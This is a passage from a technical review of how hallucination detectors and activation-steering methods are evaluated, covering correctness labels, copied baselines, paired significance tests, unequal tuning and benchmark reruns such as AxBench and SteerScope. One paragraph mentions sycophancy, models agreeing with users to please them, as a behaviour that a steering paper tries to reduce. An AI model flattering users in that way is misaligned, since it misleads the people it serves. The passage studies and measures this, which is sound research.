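Santilli and colleagues tested the same idea with seven labelling rules, eight detectors, four models and four datasets. They also had four people rate each of 450 answers. Labels from a prompted judge model and from AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human ratings. Next came ROUGE-L recall, which counted an answer as correct only if it contained the whole reference.

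In Santilli and colleagues' results, answer length is competitive with real detectors when the labels come from word overlap or text embeddings, but ranks last when they come from judges. These results are less favorable to length than those in *The Illusion of Progress*. The prompts may explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for length to vary than a request to be as brief as possible.

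A judge can share a bias with a detector too. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely if the same language model produces both the labels and the detector's scores. An answer's wording might also affect a judge's labels in the same way that it affects the scores of a detector that prompts a model for its confidence.

Papers also use different thresholds to turn similarity scores into correctness labels. Santilli and colleagues list earlier work that used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, a different word-overlap score with 0.3, and an embedding similarity with 0.9. The threshold that best matches human judgments depends on the dataset and on how wordy the model is. Much of ROUGE's poor performance may come from applying a threshold. When Janiak and colleagues compared similarity scores without thresholds against the judge's labels, ROUGE separated right from wrong answers with an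 AUROC of 0.878 on Llama, better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other alternatives.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) avoids the cutoff by measuring how quickly average answer quality rises as the most uncertain answers are discarded. It still measures quality on TriviaQA with ROUGE-L, which penalizes long answers. It also shows that a detector's score depends on the decoding method. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ordering, uncertainty based on the probability of the whole answer scores 63.0 with greedy decoding, 61.2 with DoLa and 16.0 with contrastive decoding for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA.

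### Baseline tables that recur

Detection papers often compare their methods with *HaloScope* (2024), whose results show how hard it is to trace a baseline. *HaloScope* introduced a detector that learns from unlabelled answers. The detector finds the main directions in which the model's activations vary across these answers, uses them to guess which answers are hallucinated, and trains a classifier on the guesses. For testing, *HaloScope* labels an answer correct if its score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to the reference answer, exceeds 0.5.

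*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) proposes PALE, which prompts a language model to write both truthful and false answers and compares new answers with each group. The paper uses the same labelling rule and also holds out 25% of the questions for testing. Its baseline scores are very close to those in *HaloScope*, although the two papers name different models.

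| Detector (AUROC, %) | TruthfulQA, LLaMA-2-7B-chat in *HaloScope* | TruthfulQA, "LLaMA-3.1-7B" in the PALE paper | TyDiQA, *HaloScope* | TyDiQA, PALE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 62.16 | 73.89 | 73.87 |
| Eigenscore | 51.93 | 51.92 | 46.36 | 46.38 |
| Stated confidence | 53.04 | 53.07 | 47.97 | 48.12 |
| Self-evaluation | 51.81 | 81.75 | 55.36 | 55.48 |
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 70.16 | 94.04 | 78.38 |
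| PALE | | 73.20 | | 85.34 |

The model name is probably a mistake. Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while 7 and 13 billion are LLaMA-2 sizes. Even on the same model, a new run would be unlikely to match the semantic entropy scores to within 0.03 points on all four datasets, because that detector depends on random samples. But copying alone would not produce the small differences, and the PALE paper states that every method was evaluated on the same test data. The numbers alone are not enough to determine how the table was produced.

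HaloScope's own score is the main exception to the close match, and the size of PALE's gain depends on which paper's HaloScope scores are used. PALE beats HaloScope on every dataset in the PALE paper's table. Compared with the scores reported in *HaloScope*, PALE would score lower on three of the four datasets with the LLaMA model. On OPT-6.7B, which both papers name, PALE's lead would shrink from 6–11 points to 0.5–2 points.

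The lower HaloScope scores could still come from an honest rerun. HaloScope needs several settings, including the choice of layer, and its paper describes the test answers as greedy in one place and as the product of a beam search in another. (The 81.75 for self-evaluation is probably a misprint for 51.75. If it is correct, simply asking the model to check its answer beats PALE by more than eight points.)

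Identical scores are harder to explain when the correctness labels differ. *DRIFT* (2026) labels answers with GPT-4o, but its HaloScope score for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TriviaQA is 77.40, the same score that *HaloScope* reports with BLEURT labels. In the same *DRIFT* table, HaloScope scores 85.84 on NQ-Open and 77.56 on MMLU-Pro for both Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. One match between the two models could be a coincidence, but matches on both datasets suggest a mistake in compiling the table.

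### Scores under other labels and on other data

Researchers can check the labels in a detection paper by repeating the results with a second set. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) uses a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, for its main results and repeats them with BLEURT and ROUGE-L. HaloScope averages 69.8 and 70.1 on two models with BLEURT, and 69.3 and 71.4 with ROUGE-L. These similar averages are only mildly reassuring, since BLEURT and ROUGE-L both compare the answer's text with a reference and may mislabel the same answers.

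*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses BLEURT in its main results and GPT-4o labels in an appendix. With GPT-4o labels on Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope scores 63.3 on TruthfulQA, below perplexity at 65.8. In the original *HaloScope* paper, the method led perplexity by almost 22 points on that dataset. Both the model and the labels changed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to either alone. On SciQ, a set of science questions, HaloScope keeps a large lead over perplexity (66.9 to 41.3).

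*OpenHalDet* (2026) reran detectors on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with tasks that include question answering, summaries, mathematics and code. In these tests, HaloScope averages 58.5, slightly below the 59.5 from asking the model to state its confidence. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence scores 63.5 and HaloScope 61.0, whereas *HaloScope* reported stated confidence more than 25 points behind.

HaloScope normally trains on answers to questions from the dataset it is tested on. The original paper reports good transfer, with 76.3 on TruthfulQA using directions from TriviaQA, but the classifier in that test still trained on TruthfulQA answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that every detector it analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data.

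A judge model can also serve as a detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested this on tasks in which the model answers from retrieved documents, and found that a basic judge was competitive with popular detectors. It also found that noisy labels made detection worse. Such a judge is a useful baseline alongside answer length, as long as the labels come from a different source.

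## Sample size, paired comparisons and tuning effort

Many gains and losses in recent comparisons are only one to three points, and chance alone can produce differences of that size on 817 questions. Whether a gain can be distinguished from chance depends on how often the two methods give different results on the same question and how many settings the researchers tried before reporting one.

### Wins and losses on the same questions

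When Sun compared the trained adapter TRACE-LD with greedy decoding, only the adapter gave a good answer on 72 questions (wins) and only greedy decoding did on 88 (losses). On the other 657, both succeeded or both failed. The difference is −16/817, or −2.0 points. With W wins and L losses on n questions, its standard error is

SE = √(W + L − (W − L)²/n) / n

which gives 1.5 points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −5.0 to +1.1, so the result is compatible with a five-point loss, no effect or a small gain. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 160 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 72 to 88 would happen 24% of the time.

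For a gain to be statistically significant at the 5% level, wins (W) must exceed losses (L) by about 1.96·√(W + L). If the two methods disagree on 160 questions, the required margin is 25 questions, or 3.0 percentage points. The margin falls to about 1.5 points if they disagree on only 40.

A method with a true gain of exactly 3.0 points would pass this test only half the time, so a team planning an experiment should allow for more. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain has to be about 4.3 points. Detecting a true gain of 2 points with the same 80% chance would take about 3,800 questions at the same rate of disagreement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general sample-size formula and a correction for related questions. The correction may matter for TruthfulQA, where a model can get several questions about the same kind of misconception right or wrong together.

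Most papers draw conclusions about truthfulness in general. For that purpose, even the full set of 817 questions is a sample, because Lin and colleagues could have written 817 others. It is not a sample if the aim is only to describe those 817 questions.

### The cost of a copied baseline

Now suppose that a team ran only the adapter and copied the 61.1% for greedy decoding from an earlier paper with the same questions, prompt, decoding and judge. The difference is still −2.0 points, but the team doesn't know the wins and losses. The usual fallback treats the two scores, p₁ and p₂, as independent:

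SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

An unpaired comparison of 59.1% and 61.1% on 817 questions gives a difference of −2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval of −2.0 ± 4.7. It would need about 2,000 questions to be as precise as the paired comparison is with 817.

Treating the two scores as independent widens the interval because it implies about 392 disagreements, when there were 160. The two percentages alone are consistent with anything from 16 disagreements, all of them losses, to 652. With 16 disagreements, the paired standard error would be 0.5 points and the loss would be clear; with 652, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Copying a baseline therefore makes the comparison less precise even when every setting matches, unless the earlier team released its results for each question.

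The next table repeats both calculations for three of Sun's comparisons with greedy decoding, using the original judge's marks.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Gain | Paired 95% interval | Interval from the percentages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-LD | 72 | 88 | −2.0 | −5.0 to +1.1 | −6.7 to +2.7 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 61 | 53 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 | −3.7 to +5.7 |
| Self-critique | 68 | 43 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 | −1.7 to +7.7 |

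For self-critique, the choice of calculation decides whether the gain is statistically significant.

Pairing narrows the interval around a difference only to the extent that the two methods succeed on the same questions. In an earlier run on 200 questions, Sun's paired interval for TRACE-LD was −9.0 to +10.0, almost exactly as wide as the unpaired interval. Pairing typically narrows it more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of more than 100,000 pairs of models, found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For Sun's greedy score, that rule gives a paired standard error of 1.7 points, close to the 1.5 calculated from the wins and losses.

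### Variation that the interval misses

If a model samples one answer per question, lucky and unlucky draws add to the wins and losses, so the paired interval already allows for them. It doesn't show how much of the uncertainty they cause. Wang separates the two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

At temperatures of 0.7 to 1, the second part, the variation among answers to the same question, tends to be larger, and a team can reduce it by averaging several answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them needs a lead of about 11 points for statistical significance in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging together reduce the required lead to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging does little for greedy decoding, where answers to the same question show almost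 no variation.

The spread between seeds cannot replace the confidence interval. In Sun's study, three greedy runs on the same 100 questions scored 59%, 61% and 58%, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error from the choice of questions is 4.9 points, so error bars based on the three runs would be far too short.

The paired interval does not account for changes that affect many questions in the same direction. When Sun ran the same judge again on the same answers, TRACE-LD's difference from greedy decoding changed by three points. A different training seed, prompt or software version could also shift the results of a whole run.

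In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured several of these effects on mathematics problems. They tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems, the size of their AIME'24 test, cannot exceed about 9 points. In their main results, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24 but only 0.3 on a set of 500 problems. With independent draws, a score on 817 questions would have a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points, so double-digit standard deviations are a problem of very small tests.

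Running one model on five computer clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Hardware may not account for all of that difference. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points across five clusters.

The evidence that evaluation software affects scores is weaker. One model scored 26.6% in both of two evaluation programs, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe such differences as generally one to two points. The second model's 4.5-point difference is larger, but with three seeds per program it could easily be chance.

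These effects were large enough to undo published gains. Other researchers had trained the Open-RS models from the DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10 to 15%. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models with ten seeds, the models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Of the methods applied to that starting model, only DeepScaleR improved it robustly, to 37.0% on the same test. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains from some other starting models, so the rerun does not show that the technique fails in general.

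### The best of seven settings

Suppose a baseline and all seven settings of a method would each answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and a single setting has an 18% chance of reaching 65% or more. If the scores are independent, the chance that all seven settings score below 65% is 0.82⁷, or 25%, so the best setting has a 75% chance of reaching 65%. The best setting's average score is 66.6%, an apparent gain of 6.6 points even though the method doesn't improve accuracy.

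Choosing the best of several settings raises the score less when all of them are tested on the same questions, because their scores are not independent. If any two settings disagreed as often as TRACE-LD and greedy decoding did, the average gain would be about 4.2 points on 100 questions and 1.5 on 817. The gain is even smaller when the settings are similar. Sun tried seven DoLa settings on 200 questions, and they scored between 58.0% and 60.0%, with an average of 59.1%, so choosing the best added less than a point.

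The reporting method in *Show Your Work* (2019) plots the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. It also uses the rule above, that the best of n scores is below a value only if all n are. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) explains that a smaller model can look better than a larger one under a small tuning budget and worse under a large one, so a single best score can mislead if the number of trials isn't reported.

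Choosing a method's settings on separate questions keeps lucky choices from inflating its test score. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), picks each steering strength on one half of the questions. Of its test questions, 85 to 88% were held out from this tuning, so a slight overlap remains. An appendix to *IDEEA* (2026) reports the best TruthfulQA scores of several steering methods with the settings chosen on the whole evaluation set. One method searches only over strength, ITI searches over strength and the number of heads, and the cluster-based methods have a further setting to search. The methods with more settings have more chances to benefit from luck.

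A held-out test does not help when a team runs many tests and reports only the successful ones. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons.

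*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed human ratings of min-p, a sampling method that filters tokens much as the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding does. Min-p was significantly better than competing methods in 5 of 12 comparisons before correction for multiple testing and in 1 of 12 after it.

### Tuning one method and not its rival

Researchers who propose a steering method usually search for the layer and strength that suit it. If they then run the baseline method with its published defaults, their method's measured gain over the baseline includes the benefit of that search. The defaults may suit only the model they were chosen for. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tests strengths ten times smaller on a Qwen model than on a Gemma model, because Qwen's activations at the chosen layer are smaller.

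*MedHEval* (2025), a benchmark of medical image models, tested seven methods for reducing hallucination, including VCD and DoLa, mostly at their recommended settings and left tuning to future work. One method's defaults produced nonsense on one of the models, so the team had to change them. A less obvious mismatch between settings and model would have been recorded as a poor score for the method.

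Tuning can substantially improve steering results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a lead of 0.28 to 0.32 over the strongest rival on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Roughly half of that lead, 0.14 to 0.19, comes from tuning the new method separately for each concept instead of using one shared configuration. With both of its main settings fixed, the method still beats every rival in 10 of the paper's 12 comparisons, but the size of the lead is informative only if the rivals were tuned to a similar extent.

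Using the same layer for every method and concept isn't neutral either. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best layer varies substantially between concepts and that the best strength depends on the layer.

The clearest measurements of unequal tuning come from neighbouring fields. In one of the original comparisons of the sampling method min-p, its developers tried more than twice as many settings for it as for top-p (nucleus) sampling, and more than ten times as many as for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a new search on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using 31 temperatures and six values of each method's own setting. They then drew the same number of settings for each method at random, kept the best score and repeated this 150 times. With equal numbers of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. A second search with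 a different prompt format gave it higher scores on 2 of 12 models. Choosing settings by their test results inflates all the best scores in this analysis, but because each method gets the same number of draws, the inflation no longer favours the method with the longest search.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. Of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 fixed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When Lee and colleagues tuned nine of these versions and the original, all ten performed within 1 to 2% of one another. The best learning rate for one version differed from the original's by a factor of ten. Giving every method the same learning rate therefore favours whichever method it suits. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise recommend tuning the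 temperature separately for each model, after finding that temperature could change scores by up to 15 points.

Some steering papers tune the baselines they compare against. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tunes ITI over three numbers of heads, six strengths and two ways of computing the direction. It selects the strength by calibration error, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the chosen strength is best for calibration but not necessarily for accuracy. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) searches widely in its main comparison but tries only two layers in some supplementary ones, and warns readers to interpret the two sets of results separately. Tuning the baseline does not always reduce a new method's advantage, as REAL's comparison with ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat showed.

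The compute required is now a weaker reason to skip the search for the best layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reduces a full search of 110 steered runs to 15 by ranking the layers by how well their activations separate examples with and without the target behaviour, then steering only at the top three. For the most common kind of steering vector, these 15 runs recover a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement, and the top layer alone recovers 89% with five runs. The method is less reliable for vectors built from the prompt alone, where the top-ranked layer was far from the best for hallucination on a Llama model.

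## Steering methods rerun under common conditions

Tuning a steering method doesn't help if the method doesn't suit the model. Most steering papers test a few models on behaviours that their authors chose, so a gain may depend as much on the model and the test as on the method. Several teams have since rerun published methods on other models and behaviours. Others have built benchmarks that compare many methods on the same questions with the same scoring rule, and some of these include plain prompting as one of the methods.

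### DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) reran three methods on models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families and DoLa on ten models from seven families.

For DoLa, they tried four ranges of early layers for the method to choose from, with the cutoff in its plausibility constraint set to 0.1. They kept the best range and then tried five other cutoffs from 0 to 0.9. They chose the setting with the highest MC1 on the same 817 questions that they report, which favours DoLa because the unmodified model has nothing to tune. In FACTOR, the other test in the table, a model must pick the factual continuation of a news text.

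| Model | MC1, unmodified | MC1, best DoLa | FACTOR, unmodified | FACTOR, best DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 | 31.8 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22.5 | 26.1 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.5 | 28.9 | 72 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 31.6 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25.1 | 25.1 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.9 | 31.7 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama-2-70B | 35.0 | 34.0 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.8 | 35.4 | 85 | 86 |
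| Qwen2-7B | 39 | 37.3 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44.2 | 39.2 | 82 | 82 |

Seven of the ten models do not improve on MC1, and Llama-2-7B answers three more questions correctly. Only LLaMA-7B, which the original paper used, improves clearly on both tests.

The rerun's main results and appendix give different scores for three of the unmodified models. For Qwen2-7B, the appendix lists 35.5%, which would turn DoLa's loss into a gain of 1.8 points. But that baseline row matches one of the DoLa settings to four decimal places on MC1, MC2 and MC3, so it is almost certainly a copying mistake. The table above uses the 39% from the main results. For the two 70B models, DoLa does not beat the unmodified model on either figure.

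The gain on LLaMA-7B also depends on the cutoff. DoLa scores 31.8% with a cutoff of zero, but its best score with a cutoff of 0.1 is 25.5%, slightly below the baseline. This is consistent with the constraint's heavy penalty in multiple choice. The team chose the layer range before setting the cutoff to zero, so it could have missed a better combination for some models, although scores varied little between ranges.

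Da Silva and colleagues also explain why DoLa's MC2 is so much higher without the final softmax. Every token's score is then positive, so longer answers get higher totals. They tested this on unmodified models by leaving out the softmax and adding 20 to each logit to make them all positive. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.8% for DoLa without the softmax. The bias towards long answers can therefore produce that score without any contrast between layers. With the softmax, DoLa scores 52.0%, which is still a real gain over the unmodified model's 40.6%.

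DoLa relies on the right answer becoming more probable through the later layers, as "Olympia" did in the original example. In the models the team examined, correct and incorrect answers both stay improbable and then rise at the same layer, so subtracting an early layer's prediction does little to separate them.

Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector for a task such as giving antonyms, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with ten examples and sum these averages. They add the vector to the model's activations when it processes a new word without examples. The simpler task vector is the activation at one layer after a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at that layer for the new word.

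Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer for both methods. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads and the strength, with eight values of each, which gives about 2,000 settings in a 32-layer model. The table shows how many model-task pairs recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
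| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, more than half of the combinations recover less than half of the accuracy. The search reduces that share to 24%, but it selects whichever of about 2,000 settings scores best on 50 test words, so part of the improvement must be due to luck.

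Effective settings differ widely between models. When naming a country's capital, GPT-J, which the original study of function vectors used, comes close to its best score with two of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B needs 128 heads before the vector has any effect, and keeps improving up to 512. The team compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design features, but found no pattern that explains the differences.

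### Inputs that move the wrong way

A method that works on average can still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which computes a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations between paired examples. The tests covered 40 datasets of two-choice questions and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

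For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the desired and undesired answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line through these points and called its slope the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the model the intended way. If half the questions in a dataset had a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average would still be positive, at 1, even though the vector would push the model the wrong way on half of them.

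In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Braun and colleagues later found the same kind of failure in a study of prompt types, which also used CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The answer format is part of the cause. In some datasets steering worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they built the vectors, which should have kept the vectors from favouring either letter. Two teams that arrange the options differently could therefore measure different gains from the same vector.

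Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, despite their different sizes and training. An average over behaviours therefore depends heavily on which ones a paper includes, and averages from papers that test different behaviours are weak evidence of which method is better. Changing the system or user prompt mostly weakened the vectors without disabling them.

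### Different behaviours on one scale

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a fair test of steering:

1. Test the method in open-ended conversation, or whatever setting it is meant for.
2. Measure the model's probabilities as well as the text it produces.
3. Use a measure that allows comparison between different behaviours.
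4. Compare the steered model with the unmodified one.

Two examples motivate the list. With a CAA vector for accepting changes to its programming, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose "Yes, I authorize this change" from two options, but when asked the same question without options, it answered that it could not change its tone without authorisation. Multiple choice therefore overstated the vector's effect. With a vector for short-sightedness, the model still wrote that it would wait a year for a better car, but the vector had raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39, equal to that of "latter". Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words, so judging by the written answer alone would understate this vector's effect.

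To put behaviours on one scale, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts per dataset and had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the rescaled log-likelihood of each. Their metric covers the cases where the unmodified model's preference for the behaviour is weakest. The table gives results for the 25% of continuations of each kind with the most room for improvement. The last column adds the two changes.

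| Method and target | Rise in matching text | Fall in opposing text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CAA, accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

ITI has the intended effect, while CAA's effects are small and partly in the wrong direction. The vector for short-sightedness makes both short-sighted and far-sighted text less likely, so most of its apparent suppression of far-sighted answers is a general drop in likelihood.

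Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA works less well than earlier reports suggested. The evidence is limited because the earlier reports used no measure directly equivalent to the new scale. The study tested CAA on one model, at one layer and one strength. It also scored fixed text written by another model instead of text generated by Llama, so it only partly meets its own first requirement.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

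An unmodified model is a weak baseline for steering if prompting could produce the same behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It tests whether each method can work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers to general instructions.

The 500 concepts come from the labels of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has an automatically generated label and a direction that users can steer with. The other steering methods learn a direction for each concept from 144 example answers, half with the concept and half without. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept, and the team places it before the instruction.

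A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while an answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the instruction scores 0.

The table shows average scores for Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, steered at two layers each. The last column gives the results of a separate test of how well each method detects the concept in a text.

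| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
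| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

LoReFT learns a change to the activations from the positive examples, and the paper counts it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. (The ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means scores also come with win rates against the sparse autoencoder. The text gives these as 88.0% and 61.6%, but the averages in the accompanying table are 81.8% and 58.7%.)

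Prompting has an advantage here because instruction-tuned models have already learned to include a requested topic while still answering the question, and the larger model does this better. With every steering method, raising the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction. The score gives no credit to an answer that fails any one of the three ratings.

The sparse autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because its features weren't trained to produce the concepts in their labels, and Wu and colleagues note that the labels often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Better labels alone may not be enough to improve steering. When the team used the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A direction can separate texts that contain a concept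 from those that don't without causing the model to write about it, and this gap is even clearer for the linear probe.

### Trained methods that narrowed the gap

ReFT-r1 had an average score of 0.543, more than double the 0.239 for difference of means, and scored close to prompting at one layer of the small model. Later methods improved on these results by training the intervention more directly for generation.

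*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports AxBench gains of 0.36 to 0.47 over the difference of means. Prompting scored higher than the new method on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on TruthfulQA, a personality test and an emotion test, on all three models. The paper suggests that explicit instructions are particularly good at controlling topics, so a benchmark made up of topics may exaggerate prompting's advantage. The results on the other tests also depend on which prompt the steering method was compared with. On TruthfulQA, Sun's fact-checker prompt gained 19 points by itself.

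*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains its interventions to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's activations. Its method, A-PSR, learns a direction for each layer and a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. At layer 20, it beat prompting on AxBench with both Gemma models. The improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant. In a separate test, models followed instructions more accurately with prompting and steering together than with prompting alone, but some models' output became less coherent.

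### Methods that beat prompting, with side effects counted

AxBench's score includes relevance and fluency, but a method could damage abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, among others. The 23 methods tested all use the same concepts, training data and test examples, and those that act at one layer all use layer 20.

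The next table shows changes from the unmodified Gemma-2-2B on AxBench's 0-to-2 scales. The last column is the share of the gain in overall score that remains when the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
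| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR, LoReFT and FLAS (which uses an extra network to generate the intervention from a description of the concept) all express the concept more strongly than the model-written prompt, but they also lose more relevance. For each point gained in concept, the model-written prompt loses 0.12 points of relevance, A-PSR 0.37 and the difference of means 0.84. Results also vary between prompts. The fixed instruction gains less in concept than the model-written prompt and loses almost three times as much relevance, so a steering method could outperform one of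 these prompts but not the other.

SteerScope also scales each of eleven side-effect measures by its range and averages them. At its selected strength, A-PSR raises concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR still beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. But no steering method, at any strength tested, produces more concept expression than the model-written prompt without also causing larger average side effects.

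Prompting is not better for every purpose. A-PSR has stronger effects than this prompt, and a user who needs them may accept its side effects. The average also gives bias twice the weight of mathematics, because two of the eleven measures test bias and only one tests mathematics. Other applications would need different weights. The methods rank differently on different side effects, and these rankings agree less on the 2B model than on the 9B.

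Within each method, side effects generally grow with the intended effect as steering gets stronger, but weak steering sometimes slightly improved the other measures. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these improvements, so they depend on the direction and would not come from just any small disturbance.

Side effects also depend on which behaviour is steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that the same method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 4 points when it steered for compassion and by about 16 when it steered for honesty. The paper attributes the larger loss to ordinary tokens that fall on the dishonest side of the method's decision boundary, which leads the method to correct text that needed no correction. Reporting only the compassion result would make the method look nearly harmless.

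### Safety behaviours that change together

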